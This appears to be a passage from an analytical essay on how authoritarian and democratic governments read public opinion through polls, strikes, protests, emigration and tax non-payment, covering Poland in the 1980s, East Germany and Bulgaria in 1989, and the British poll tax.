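| Who was asking | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| CBOS, 1984 to 1985 | 24% to 44% |
| OBOP, the radio and television centre | 12% in 1977, 28% in 1985 |
| Press research centre in Kraków | 33% in 1980, 50% in late 1984 |
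| Universities and the Academy of Sciences, 1982 to 1985 | mostly 3% to 14% |

The comparison is rough, because the academics drew random samples of addresses while CBOS filled quotas, and Lutyńska suspected that some interviewers under-reported refusals. Still, the gap is wide, and interviewers had no doubt that distrust of the institution that sent them was the cause. Some hid its name and claimed to come from Warsaw University. One person they approached predicted that the papers would go "somewhere up there" and that the newspapers would then print what they liked. Another said, "If someone looks through this, they'll lock me up". A software interviewer sent by the same institution would presumably have met the same suspicion.

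A CBOS survey about democracy in August 1984 had the highest refusal rate, 44%, and one about price rises the following February had the lowest, 24%. People may have been more willing to discuss prices than democracy, but two surveys are weak evidence for this, and the second covered only towns.

In a quota sample, interviewers replace people who refuse with people who agree, so the result leaves out the refusals. Mason reports that measured confidence in Solidarity fell from over 90% in 1981 to between 11% and 13% in 1984 and 1985. If 40 in every 100 people still trusted the union, but 24 of them refused an interview and half of the other 16 were afraid to admit their view, only 8 would say they trusted it. If 20 of the remaining 60 people also refused, the refusal rate would be 44%, as in the democracy survey, and the poll would put trust in Solidarity at 8 out of 56, or 14%.

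The true figure may well have been low. Mason describes real apathy after martial law, and trust fell in nearly every institution, official or not. People also refused for opposite reasons. Lutyńska's list of frequent refusers includes former internees and opposition sympathisers, but also police, soldiers and senior officials. But nobody reading the poll could have told apathy from caution. Jasiewicz, writing about an academic survey of 1984, warned that respondents would be less open than in 1980 and 1981, and *The Institutional Context of Social Investigations in Poland* finds that Poles gave franker answers whenever public life became a little freer. When measured confidence in Solidarity reached 75% in March 1989, people had presumably changed their minds and also become more willing to say what they thought, but nobody can now tell how much each change contributed.

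### The warnings of 1987 and the strikes of 1988

Despite their faults, the polls gave useful warnings. Przystanek Historia's *Czy w takiej rzeczywistości Polacy mieli ochotę na uczestnictwo w polityce?* notes that CBOS found a very clear fall in optimism during 1987, mostly about the economy. In November of that year the government held a referendum on its economic reforms. The referendum needed the support of a majority of all eligible voters, and too few people turned out. The government went ahead with the reforms anyway, as Mason records.

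The government raised prices steeply in early 1988. Workers struck in April and May and again in August. These strikes were smaller than those of 1980, but on 31 August the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, met Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, and the meeting led to formal talks the next February. The government had been able to carry on after a gloomy poll and even a lost referendum, which did not stop work in the shipyards, but it could not carry on in the same way through a strike. The economy was also failing, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had begun to promise not to interfere in Eastern Europe, but both pressures were already present during the winter, when the government was still pressing on.

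### What the party expected in June 1989

The talks led to an election that the party did not expect to lose. The party reserved 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, for itself and its allied parties, which it called the coalition. Elections were free for the other 161 seats and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. Of the reserved seats, 35 were for leading figures on a national list, who ran unopposed but needed the votes of half of those voting nationwide.

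The leadership studied the polls closely and, on 2 May, decided to keep them secret. Codogni (2011) traces them through the party's archives in *Anatomia klęski*. CBOS figures sent to the Politburo on 23 May put the coalition at 15% and the opposition at about 40%, and only 34% of the party's members meant to vote for its candidates. Leaders took comfort in the 45% who were undecided. Janusz Reykowski, a psychologist and Politburo member who designed the campaign, thought voters would tire of Solidarity's propaganda and side with whoever was loudest in the final week.

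These figures gave little reason for comfort, because the coalition needed 35 of the 45 undecided points, or nearly four in every five, to draw level with the opposition. On the same day, OBOP put the opposition at 55%, a majority even if every undecided voter chose the coalition.

CBOS also forecast the Senate, using a sample of 10,074 people. It expected the first round to settle 55 seats, 40 for Solidarity and 15 for the coalition. A few days earlier, two researchers working for a French newspaper had hired interviewers from a company that was in effect part of CBOS. Their poll of 1,495 people gave Solidarity 90% of the seats. Either respondents answered more frankly for a foreign newspaper, or its analysts were franker than those at CBOS. The newspaper didn't believe the result and reported that Solidarity would take two thirds of the vote.

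The party's less formal sources gave mixed signals. Regional committees sent reassuring reports through April and most of May. But in big factories near Wrocław, only 11 to 18 percent of the party members at a meeting would sign a candidate's nomination papers. In one village, two people came to hear the party's candidate, and the organisers cancelled the meeting. A week later, about 200 came to hear Solidarity's candidate. Signing a form or giving up an evening took little effort, but more than answering a pollster.

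On 30 May, five days before the vote, Jaruzelski told the party secretariat that 51% to 60% of the Senate would be a good result and less than 40% a very bad one. Reykowski and two colleagues had written a paper on what might go wrong. In its worst case, "defeat", the opposition would win more than 70% of the Senate and voters would reject many candidates on the national list. They thought this unlikely and set it aside, partly because it would have called for "special measures".

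Solidarity won 92 of the 100 Senate seats and 160 of the 161 free seats in the Sejm in the first round, according to Przystanek Historia's *June elections*. Only two people on the national list won seats, and the prime minister and Kiszczak were among those who lost. Solidarity took seven more Senate seats in the second round, according to IPN's *The elections of 4 June 1989*, and agreed to let the coalition fill the 33 empty list seats. By the end of August Poland had a prime minister from the opposition. The polls had been wrong about turnout. Both sides expected it to reach 80%, but *Wybory parlamentarne 1989* (2018) puts it at 62.7%.

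Ligarski argues in *Sondażowy zawrót głowy AD 1989* that the polls had made the result more or less clear by mid-May and that both sides largely feigned their famous shock. For the party, this is hard to reconcile with Codogni's records, since Jaruzelski was speaking in a closed meeting and had no audience to impress. On Solidarity's side, Bogdan Zdrojewski, a sociologist who polled for the union in Wrocław, forecast that it would win two thirds of the vote, and activists there and in Poznań thought this too optimistic. In his survey, nearly 80% of voters planned to cross out names on the national list. He also handled refusals more carefully than a quota sample does, by counting half of the people who refused because the interviewers came from Solidarity as government voters.

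### Polls without the threat of a strike

The Polish case gives mixed evidence on whether polls can replace strikes. The government had outlawed its critics, yet an institute it had set up itself gave it broadly correct warnings in 1987 and 1989, and by 1989 several pollsters were doing so. The leadership misread the second warning because it hoped the undecided would save it, and no polling method can prevent that. A strike is harder to misread, since officials cannot count the people outside the shipyard as undecided. But the government shot workers in 1970 and sent in the army in 1981, so even strikes did not determine how it would respond.

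Unlike the strikes of 1980, the confidential polls also could not create common knowledge. Mason argues that published polls partly did so in the later 1980s, by giving Poles a sense of what they collectively wanted and exposing how little support the party had. The leaders who hid the May figures seem to have understood that publishing them could have this effect.

The trial also lacked its most important condition, an economy that could run without its workers. Solidarity was illegal for most of the decade, but the mines, shipyards and steelworks still needed people to work in them, and the government knew from experience that the discontent recorded in a bad poll might lead to strikes. Poland therefore shows how polls worked when a strike might follow, but it offers no evidence on how closely Jaruzelski would have read them without that threat.

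## East Germany and Bulgaria in 1989: regimes that knew and still fell

Three communist rulers in Eastern Europe lost power within ten weeks in late 1989: Erich Honecker in East Germany, Todor Zhivkov in Bulgaria and Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania. Ceaușescu seems not to have expected it. On 21 December he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. Tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in 1968 for denouncing the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but this crowd jeered, and his shock was visible on television. Four days later soldiers shot him and his wife. Honecker and Zhivkov lost power before Ceaușescu did, even though they had far better information about what people thought.

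### When a ruler can believe the applause

Wintrobe, who set out the dictator's dilemma in 1998, concluded that rulers who frighten people are less secure, because they cannot tell how many want them gone. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that such rulers need not be less secure, because the police who scare people into applauding can also break up a revolt. They use a model to weigh the two effects against each other.

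In the model a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both start with the same estimate, *p*, that the ruler is popular. They then watch how the public behaves. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular ruler receives it with probability *q*, because some citizens pretend. A regime's repressiveness affects two things at once: the more repressive it is, the higher *q* is, and the less it costs the ruler to call out the security forces. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a ruler who appears popular really is popular is

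*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise forces. Mobilising always prevents a revolt but is expensive. If the ruler does not mobilise, the opposition can mount a challenge, which succeeds only against an unpopular ruler. The opposition loses *k* by mounting a challenge, measured as a share of the value of holding power, so it mounts one when the chance that the ruler is unpopular is greater than *k*.

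Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.3. In a mild regime where *q* is 0.25, there is about a 73% chance that apparent support is real. The 27% chance that the ruler is unpopular is below the 30% needed to justify a challenge, so the ruler is safe without mobilising troops. In a harsh regime where *q* is 0.9, the chance that apparent support is real falls to about 43%. The opposition will challenge unless it sees troops, so the ruler must either mobilise, perhaps unnecessarily, or gamble on the 43% chance of being popular. Mobilising is the better choice if it costs less than about 57% of what power is worth. The ruler faces this choice once *q* exceeds about 0.29.

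Very repressive rulers call out their forces, because they already pay for them and do not trust public displays of support. Moderately repressive rulers may gamble on not calling them out, and Gehlbach and colleagues see Ceaușescu as a ruler who gambled and lost. Open protest removes the dilemma, because everyone then knows the ruler is unpopular and the only sensible course is to call out the forces.

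A managed election can improve the gamble. The ruler decides in advance how far to rig it, for example by choosing which opponents may stand and where observers may work. In the best design for the ruler, a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins as often as possible while a victory still deters a challenge. With *q* at 0.9, an unpopular ruler can win 32% of the time. A victory then raises the estimated chance that the ruler is popular from 43% to 70%, just enough to deter a challenge.

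| Chance that an unpopular ruler appears popular (*q*) | Credibility of apparent support | Chance of surviving without troops | The same, with a managed election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 100% | no election needed |
| 0.50 | 57% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 43% | 61% |

The harsher the regime, the more honest its elections have to be, because public applause is weaker evidence of support and the vote has to provide what is missing. The ruler can also lose, as Jaruzelski's party did in June 1989 and Augusto Pinochet did in Chile's 1988 plebiscite. Elections do not necessarily make rulers less repressive. A ruler who expects a credible victory may repress more than before, although one who faces few limits on repression may repress less.

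The East German government could learn nothing about public opinion from its elections, because it won them by the same margin whatever people thought. After the local elections of 7 May 1989, officials announced that 98.85% of voters had approved the single list of candidates. Activists who had watched the counting in some polling stations found many more votes against the list than officials reported there, so the public learned mainly that the government had lied.

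### Mondays in Leipzig

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which Soviet tanks put down. Lohmann (1997) writes in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that the country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 25 September 1989 people who had attended the Monday prayers for peace in Leipzig's churches marched through the city, and they and others marched again on each of the next twelve Mondays.

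The crowds grew quickly for a city of about half a million people. The figures for the first three dates below come from *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989*, both by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke. The fourth comes from German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, and the last from Lohmann.

| Monday | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| 2 October | up to 20,000 |
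| 9 October | at least 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) attributes the growth of the protests to what people learned from the size of each crowd. East Germans knew how the state had treated them but could not easily find out how it had treated everyone else. The size of a march made some of this private knowledge public.

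In a hypothetical city, 2,000 dissidents will march whatever happens. The 100,000 other adults march only if the state has harmed them, and then only one time in ten. If the state has harmed 10% of these adults, 1,000 of them join the dissidents and the crowd is 3,000. If it has harmed 60%, 6,000 join and the crowd is 8,000. The dissidents would come in either case, so people learn nothing about the harm from their turnout, but the 6,000 others show everyone that most of their neighbours have the same grievance. People who had thought they were merely unlucky are then readier to march the following Monday. If only 3,000 had come, people would have concluded that the state was tolerable and gone home.

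The same crowd can be good or bad news for the government, depending on the turnout expected. Suppose the police promise not to arrest anyone, and three in ten of those harmed now march. The crowd should be 5,000 if the state has harmed few people and 20,000 if it has harmed many. A turnout of 5,000, larger than the 3,000 in the first example, would reassure the government.

On 9 October few people in Leipzig expected the police to hold back. The police had injured or seized hundreds of protesters during the previous week, and the authorities kept Western correspondents out of the city that night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany*. Activists handed out 30,000 leaflets asking marchers and police to avoid violence. About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting. When at least 70,000 people came, the Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat, Honecker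 was not available in Berlin, and the forces withdrew, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke. Two East Germans filmed the march from a church tower, and West German television, which most East Germans could receive, broadcast the footage the next day. Such coverage encouraged people elsewhere to join in, according to DW. The Politburo removed Honecker eight days after the march.

Gehlbach and colleagues' model does not fit that night well, because in the model a ruler who mobilises always survives. Honecker's government had mobilised. It could have fired on the crowd, as the Polish army did in 1970, but local commanders were unwilling to shoot at 70,000 people without clear orders. Soviet troops had put down the 1953 revolt, but this time they stayed in their barracks.

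The demonstrations, 42 in all, came in five waves until 1991, but they shrank after the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Lohmann argues that turnout fell because by then everybody knew what the earlier crowds had revealed. But the protesters' main demands had been partly met, so turnout could also have fallen because people were more satisfied.

East Germany also had opinion polls. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig ran anonymous written surveys, usually with more than 1,000 respondents. Lohmann judges that the results had a negligible effect on the course of the revolution because the public was largely unaware of them. In her account, the size of the crowd mattered because people could see it.

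Even a ruler with perfect polls might not have been able to predict the revolt. Lohmann gives an example with ten people, in which a revolt succeeds if at least three join. Everyone would gain equally from a new government, but what each person would lose by joining varies at random. People join only if the chance of tipping the balance is worth that loss. The example has three stable outcomes. In the first, nobody joins because nobody expects anyone else to. In the second, each person joins with a probability of 3.6%, and the revolt succeeds less than once in 200 attempts. In the third, each person joins with a probability of 28%, and the revolt succeeds 57% of the time. The people and their grievances are the same in all three, so a secret police force that knew everything about them except what they expected of each other could not predict which outcome would occur.

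The example came out of a dispute over a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990. Many said they had believed their own participation mattered, and the German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their chances, which helps explain why they marched. Lohmann replies that people who had just won a revolution were bound to remember feeling influential, and that they had no reason to answer accurately. Opp finds her model unrealistic and short of data. Her objection to the survey is the stronger point, because nobody asked the same questions before the marches, when the answers would have been most useful but also most dangerous to give.

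### Leaving as well as marching

East Germans could also refuse by leaving, an option Poles mostly lacked. Nearly three million had left for West Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and West Germany treated any who arrived as citizens. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". People who leave usually stop taking part in local protest, so a government that loses its unhappiest citizens may find the rest easier to rule. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, notes that exit and voice had mostly been alternatives, but that in 1989 mass departures and mass demonstrations together brought down the regime.

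In the summer of 1989 tens of thousands of people left East Germany through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Leaving was a credible signal of discontent because it involved hardship. A survey of people who emigrated between August and November, cited by Lohmann, found that 35% of those looking for work in West Germany had not found a job by the winter, and 19% of the whole sample were thinking of going back. Anyone could see the departures, because colleagues and neighbours were suddenly missing. They also hurt the state directly, since hospitals and factories lost staff they could not easily replace.

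The government closed the borders on 3 October, which left unhappy people with protest as their main outlet. The Leipzig crowd more than tripled the following Monday. The closure probably contributed, but the state's fortieth anniversary and the arrests that accompanied it fell in the same week, so nobody can say how much. In September, some marchers had chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". The second slogan was arguably more worrying for the party, because it came from people who intended to change the country.

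The leadership could learn less about its policies from emigration than the number of people leaving might suggest. People leave bad governments, but they also leave tolerable ones for a richer neighbour that offers them citizenship and welfare.

### What the leaders knew

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and well over 100,000 informers. In Erfurt alone it opened 3,000 of the 90,000 letters people posted each day. In September 1989 it sent the leadership a reasonable diagnosis of why people were leaving, which included poor supplies of goods, bad medical care and restrictions on travel.

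The political scientist Martin Dimitrov spent years in the archives of communist parties and secret police forces and concluded that such regimes can solve the dictator's dilemma. In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he distinguished information that citizens volunteer, mainly through complaints, from information that the state extracts. Someone who writes to the authorities about a flat or an unpaid pension has little reason to lie about wanting it, so complaints are largely free of preference falsification. Surveillance is harder to interpret because people may suspect that they are being watched and change their behavior. Officials also collected political jokes, and in one Bulgarian report even dreams, but could do little with either, since people may joke about the leader simply because they enjoy jokes.

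Dimitrov expected complaints to rise as the regimes approached collapse, but the archives showed that they fell. Officials at the time understood that people write to a government they think might help and stop writing when they no longer trust it, so they treated the decline as a warning rather than a sign of contentment. Complaints are still limited evidence, because a woman's request for a bigger flat doesn't show whether she would join a march.

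According to Dimitrov, the Bulgarian government in the 1980s knew in great detail how unpopular it was, and the East European regimes generally saw 1989 coming. They could not act on this knowledge for two reasons. Buying off discontent required economic growth, which had slowed. Suppressing it by arresting a few people required everyone else to be somewhat afraid, and fear had fallen so low that only mass repression would have worked, which the regimes no longer had the capacity to carry out. At the end of October 1989, East Germany's planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that merely stopping the country's foreign debt from growing would mean cutting living standards by 25% to 30%, which would make the country ungovernable.

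Popplewell (1992), in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution and gave the party a distorted picture of society, which strengthened its resistance to reform. Stasi officers shared the party's ideology, so even during the revolution they believed that presenting party policy more vigorously would cure the discontent. A former analyst recalled that reports began with ordinary people's remarks, but that each level of the hierarchy condensed them until the original information no longer reached headquarters.

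The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A report can describe shortages correctly and still recommend better propaganda, just as Stalin's officials recorded empty granaries and concluded that peasants were hiding grain. Popplewell also wrote from the first Stasi papers to be published, while Dimitrov had decades of further archives and knows Bulgaria best. There is strong evidence that leaders knew about the discontent but much weaker evidence that they expected it to topple them, and Lohmann's ten-person example suggests why. Better advice might still have helped them. Reforms would have been easier in 1985 than in 1989, although East German leaders could reasonably fear that a reformed East Germany would have no reason to exist beside West Germany.

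Bulgaria had no marches on Leipzig's scale. In the spring of 1989 Zhivkov, who had ruled for 35 years, stepped up a campaign to force the country's ethnic Turks to assimilate. More than 300,000 left for Turkey, and farms ran short of workers at harvest time. RFE/RL describes the campaign as a key issue that turned the foreign minister, Petar Mladenov, and other party reformers against Zhivkov. They removed him on 10 November, the day after the Berlin Wall opened.

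Dimitrov's archival work suggests that the plotters dared to act only after reading security service reports of growing unrest. Zhivkov had good reports on the plot too, but could not stop it. His surveillance system thus helped to bring him down, because his rivals also received its reports. Each of them learned that the public was turning against Zhivkov and could assume that the others had read the same thing, so a secret report created common knowledge among a few powerful men, as a crowd does among citizens. The reports were not the only cause. Mladenov reportedly briefed the Soviet leadership in Moscow shortly before the coup, and the participants' memoirs contradict each other about who did what. The party kept power for another 18 months, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Introductory Essay*.

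### Protest and concessions in other dictatorships

Three collapses in one year, all in communist Eastern Europe, are a narrow basis for general claims. Several political scientists have tested similar ideas on larger samples. Ruth Kricheli, Yair Livne and Beatriz Magaloni argued that repression deters protest, so protests are rarer in harsher regimes, but those that occur are stronger evidence of discontent and more likely to bring the regime down. They found support for both effects in data on autocracies since the Second World War.

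Johansen (2025), in *Unsurprising Protests?*, uses monthly records from 2003 to 2019 to study when autocracies make concessions. The paper starts from Lohmann's idea that a protest's success depends on how large it is compared with what the government expected. Rulers who allow some elections and some free speech should have better estimates of the opposition's strength, so a big crowd should surprise them less.

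Larger protests made a concession in the following month more likely, but the effect was weaker in autocracies with more democratic institutions. Johansen's estimates imply that a crowd ten times larger raises the odds of a concession by about 30% in a country that scores 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy, but by only about 6% in one that scores 0.6. Freedom of expression also weakened the effect, while having elected officials did not. Johansen takes this as a sign that information explains the pattern, because free speech informs a government continuously and elections only occasionally.

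The same results could also arise because marching is usually safer where people can speak freely, so a large crowd proves less. The measure of concessions is also loose. It counts any month in which news reports recorded officials yielding to opponents, activists or campaign groups, or offering to cooperate with them. A promise of talks would count, and promises like those Ceaușescu made from a balcony might too.

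Johansen also cites a study of Muslim-majority countries by Charles Butcher and Jonathan Pinckney, which is better evidence for the role of surprise. Protests there tend to be larger on Fridays, when people are already gathered for prayers. The extra Friday turnout made concessions less likely. Governments know to expect larger crowds on Fridays and can discount the extra marchers, even though those marchers block the streets as much as any others.

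Information that reaches the public has a different effect from information that reaches only the ruler. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015), in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability*, measured how many of 240 economic statistics each of 125 countries reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. Published figures on growth or prices let citizens check their own impression of the economy, and each citizen knows that others can read them. Among autocracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in this openness went with a 40% to 50% higher risk that a revolt or a move to democracy would end the regime. More open autocracies also had more general strikes and anti-government demonstrations.

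The result is suggestive but fragile, because it rests on about 30 collapses and in some versions of the analysis could plausibly be due to chance. Hollyer and colleagues say they have not shown that openness causes unrest. A government that is already weak might, for instance, publish more figures to please its critics. But if weakness explained the result, openness should also be associated with more assassinations, guerrilla wars and coups. It was associated with no more assassinations or guerrilla wars, and with fewer coups. In democracies it was associated with greater stability, perhaps because voters who learn that the economy is doing badly can wait for the next election.

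## The British poll tax: mass non-payment in a country with polls and elections

In 1990, millions of people in Britain stopped paying a new local tax, although pollsters regularly asked about it, newspapers were free to attack it, and opponents could vote in a general election due by the middle of 1992.

British councils had long raised money through the rates, a property tax that dated back to 1601. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government replaced the domestic rates with a flat charge on every adult, officially the community charge but generally known as the poll tax. It began in Scotland in April 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. Smith, in *Lessons from the British Poll Tax Disaster*, traces it to the theory that voters would favour thriftier councils if every adult paid the same sum and that sum rose with council spending. Only heads of household and landlords had paid the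 domestic rates, so other adults could vote for higher spending without paying for it directly. Students and the unemployed paid a fifth of the new charge, and most other adults paid all of it, whatever their income.

### What ministers knew before the first bill

In *Local Government Finance Studies*, a 1985 cabinet paper released in 2014, the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, warned colleagues that a poll tax would be "completely unworkable and politically catastrophic". These are separate predictions. A policy is politically catastrophic if voters punish the government for it, and unworkable if the government cannot carry it out at a reasonable cost, perhaps because it depends on people who refuse to cooperate. Many people resent income tax, but employers deduct it from their wages, so the resentment costs the Treasury little.

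Ministers had warnings of both dangers. *Downing Street files reveal how Oliver Letwin kept poll tax plans alive* reports that the home secretary, Douglas Hurd, compared the likely enforcement problems to collecting television licence fees in west Belfast. Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, records a minister saying that the new tax might cost up to twice as much to collect as the rates.

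More than two years before the first English bills, polling showed that most people opposed the tax. Ipsos' *The Community Charge* gives 43% in favour and 39% against in June 1987, but 65% against by the end of December. In March 1990, when the question was worded differently, 76% disapproved.

The government had calculated that 58% of households would gain from the change. Smith points out that the biggest gains went to households with one adult, while those with more than two usually lost. Because each adult had a vote, the share of households that gained could overstate the share of voters who did. For example, if gaining households averaged 1.5 adults and losing ones 2.4 (invented figures), only 46% of adults would have lived in a household that gained.

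Conservatives were also worried. In January 1990 the environment secretary, Chris Patten, told Thatcher that as many as 83 Conservative MPs might rebel. By 5 March Labour led by 18.5 points, and later that month the Conservatives lost Mid-Staffordshire, their worst by-election defeat of its kind in 50 years, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1990*. The BBC's *National Archives* dates Thatcher's change of mind to the same month, after a pensioner from Great Snoring, Norfolk, wrote that he and his wife would pay more than twice as much as before. On 25 March the new chancellor, John Major, agreed with her that a "radical review" was needed.

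Six days later a demonstration in London ended in a riot in Trafalgar Square. Estimates of the crowd run from 70,000 to more than 200,000. The riot injured 113 people, and the police arrested 339. The riot may have made the review more urgent, but Thatcher already knew that people hated the tax. The march also revealed less to the public than the Leipzig marches of 1989 did, because published polls had shown for two years that most people opposed the tax.

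### What non-payment added

Ministers knew much less about whether people would pay. Scotland should have given them a year's notice. In November 1988 a Scottish National Party candidate won a by-election in Govan on a promise not to pay, and by April 1990 nearly one million of the 3.7 million Scots liable for the tax had not paid, according to the chronology in Preston's *Resistance to the Poll Tax* (2003). Yet in October 1990 a Scottish minister said the government did not hold collection figures centrally (Hansard, 1990).

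The government in London was no better informed. Thatcher's office asked for the latest position on non-payment after press stories about it, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 letter to Patten PS* (2016). Patten's department had only anecdotal figures, according to the foundation's entry for *Non-Collection of the Community Charge* (2016), from the same file of May and June 1990. Earlier, while Lawson was chancellor, the Treasury considered a proposal to evaluate the tax. An official called the proposal a "barmy idea" and Lawson agreed, according to the foundation's *Proposed policy evaluation of Community Charge* (2018).

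Danny Burns, who helped organise the campaign in Bristol, recalled at the seminar that Preston edited that news of it had spread through pubs and crèches, and that the establishment "didn't know it was happening at all". Campaigners may enjoy remembering it that way, but the files also suggest that ministers knew little.

Early figures were also hard to interpret. The BBC's *One in five yet to pay poll tax* reported that one in five people in England and Wales had paid nothing by the end of June 1990. The government replied that 30% of ratepayers had paid nothing by the same point in 1989. This was a good argument, because slow payment of a new tax is weak evidence of refusal if people are also slow to pay a tax they accept. It took time to tell late payers from refusers. The figures below, from Hansard (1991), are percentages of the income that English councils had budgeted to receive from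 the first year's tax.

| Type of council | Collected by September 1990 | By March 1991 | By September 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shire districts | 47 | 92 | 96 |
| Outer London | 44 | 89 | 94 |
| Metropolitan districts | 44 | 87 | 93 |
| Inner London | 34 | 79 | 86 |

At the end of the first year £1.03 billion was unpaid, about a tenth of the total, and councils collected half of that over the next six months. Most people eventually paid, but collecting the tax took a great deal of enforcement. By the end of 1991 the authorities in England and Wales had issued about 11 million summonses and courts had made 8.1 million liability orders, some of them against the same people in different years, according to Hansard (1992). By September 1991 courts had held 4.2 million hearings without the defendant present and had sent 90 people to prison, according to Statewatch's *Poll tax figures* (1992).

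Collecting the poll tax cost English councils about £1.4 billion over three years, or 6% of the expected yield (Hansard, 1993). Refusal to pay does not explain all of this cost. In July 1990 the government estimated that collecting the tax in England and Wales would cost £420 million that year, twice the cost of collecting the rates. But 38 million people owed the tax, compared with 19 million ratepayers, so the cost per person was almost the same (Hansard, 1990).

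Non-payment could also lead to more non-payment if councils raised bills to make up for it. A council that needs £390 from each adult and expects a tenth of them not to pay has to bill everyone about £433. Besley, Preston and Ridge (1993), in *Fiscal Anarchy in the U.K.*, found that higher charges led to more non-payment and that enforcement reduced it.

Refusing to pay a tax is weaker evidence than a strike of how strongly people object. Strikers lose wages, while non-payers keep their money until a court makes them pay, and some may withhold it only because they expect to get away with it. But non-payment is much better evidence than a poll of whether the government can collect the tax, because it measures collection directly.

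The effect outlasted the tax. Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, studied 346 councils in England and Wales over 30 years. In their model people pay because they fear punishment, because they think they should, and because they care about their reputation. The more people evade, the less shame there is in it, so high evasion in one year raises evasion in the next. After a temporary shock, non-payment returns to normal gradually:

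non-payment after *t* years = normal rate + *b* × *a*<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *b* is the initial jump and *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over each year. With a normal rate of 3%, a jump of 9 points and an *a* of 0.7, all invented, non-payment would go from 12% to 9.3% and then 7.4%.

Average non-payment was just under 3% before the poll tax, between 10% and 15% during it, and 6.3% in the first two years of its replacement. Councils with high non-payment under the poll tax still had more than other councils about ten years later, though the two groups had been similar in the 1980s. There was no similar gap in the business taxes that the same councils collected, so poor administration is an unlikely explanation. Besley and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at about £5 billion in 2009 prices, half of it lost after the poll tax had ended. An official in 1994 who used the level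 of non-payment to judge public opinion of the new tax would have been misled.

### What ended the tax

In November 1990 Michael Heseltine, a Conservative critic of the tax, challenged Thatcher for the party leadership, and she resigned. Smith judges that the tax was almost certainly the main reason for the challenge. High interest rates, falling house prices and a quarrel over Europe also weakened her. Major won the contest and put Heseltine in charge of replacing the tax.

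In March 1991 the government cut every bill by £140 and raised VAT, a sales tax, to cover the £4.25 billion cost. Two days later Heseltine announced that a new tax would replace the charge. In his statement (Hansard, 1991), he listed fairness and ease of collection as separate tests of a good local tax, but the reason he gave for abolition was that the public "have not been persuaded that the charge is fair". A minister had good reason not to credit the abolition to people who were breaking the law. Council tax, which is based mainly on the value of the home, replaced the charge in April 1993.

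Unpopularity alone might have been enough to end the tax, since Conservative MPs feared for their seats. But the government could have kept a cheaper version, as Thatcher had tried to do in 1990, and hoped that people would get used to it. Non-payment made this option less attractive, because councils were already £1 billion short. Halfway through the second year, they had collected 39% of the expected income, compared with 45% at the same point in the first, although bills were lower. These figures came too late to influence the decision to abolish the tax, and the comparison is imperfect, because councils had to send out new bills after the cut and people had less reason to pay a tax that was going to be abolished.

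Unlike the strikes in Poland, polls in Britain gave the government an idea of what people would accept instead. On 8 March 1991 Ipsos found that 9% wanted to keep the tax, 52% wanted one based only on the value of homes, and 31% wanted a mixture of property value and a flat charge.

### Does protest inform or persuade?

The poll tax is an unusually clear case of protest changing policy in a democracy. A correspondent quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, says it is easy to find protests that changed things in dictatorships but harder in democracies. It is hard to tell whether a protest caused a policy change, partly because large protests happen where opinion is already changing, so the policy might have changed anyway.

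Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get round this problem. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away from some of them, and rain on a given day presumably has nothing to do with local politics. If places that stayed dry later differed from otherwise similar places where it rained, the likely cause was the size of the rally. The places that stayed dry later had a stronger local movement, more support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in 2010. Members of Congress from districts with large protests also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought well over one more Republican vote.

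Madestam and colleagues conclude that protest changed people's views as well as revealing them. A crowd that is larger because the weather was sunny gives a politician no new information about what people already thought. In the Muslim-majority countries described earlier, governments seem to have discounted the extra marchers who turned up on Fridays. American legislators may have failed to discount for sunshine, or they may have responded to voters whom the rallies had persuaded. If the rallies did persuade voters, a protest can be a misleading measure of opinion, because it partly creates the opinion it appears to reveal.

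A weakness of this method is that rain affects many things besides rallies. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has collected nearly 200 variables that researchers have linked to the weather, and any that also influence voting could distort the result.

Other research also suggests that legislators learn from protest. The political scientist Daniel Gillion found that members of Congress became more likely to support the interests of racial minorities after minority protests in their districts. Magali Fassiotto and Sarah Soule studied protests about women's issues and found that Congress paid more attention when the message was clear. Neither study had a near-experiment like the rain, so changing public opinion may explain part of both results.

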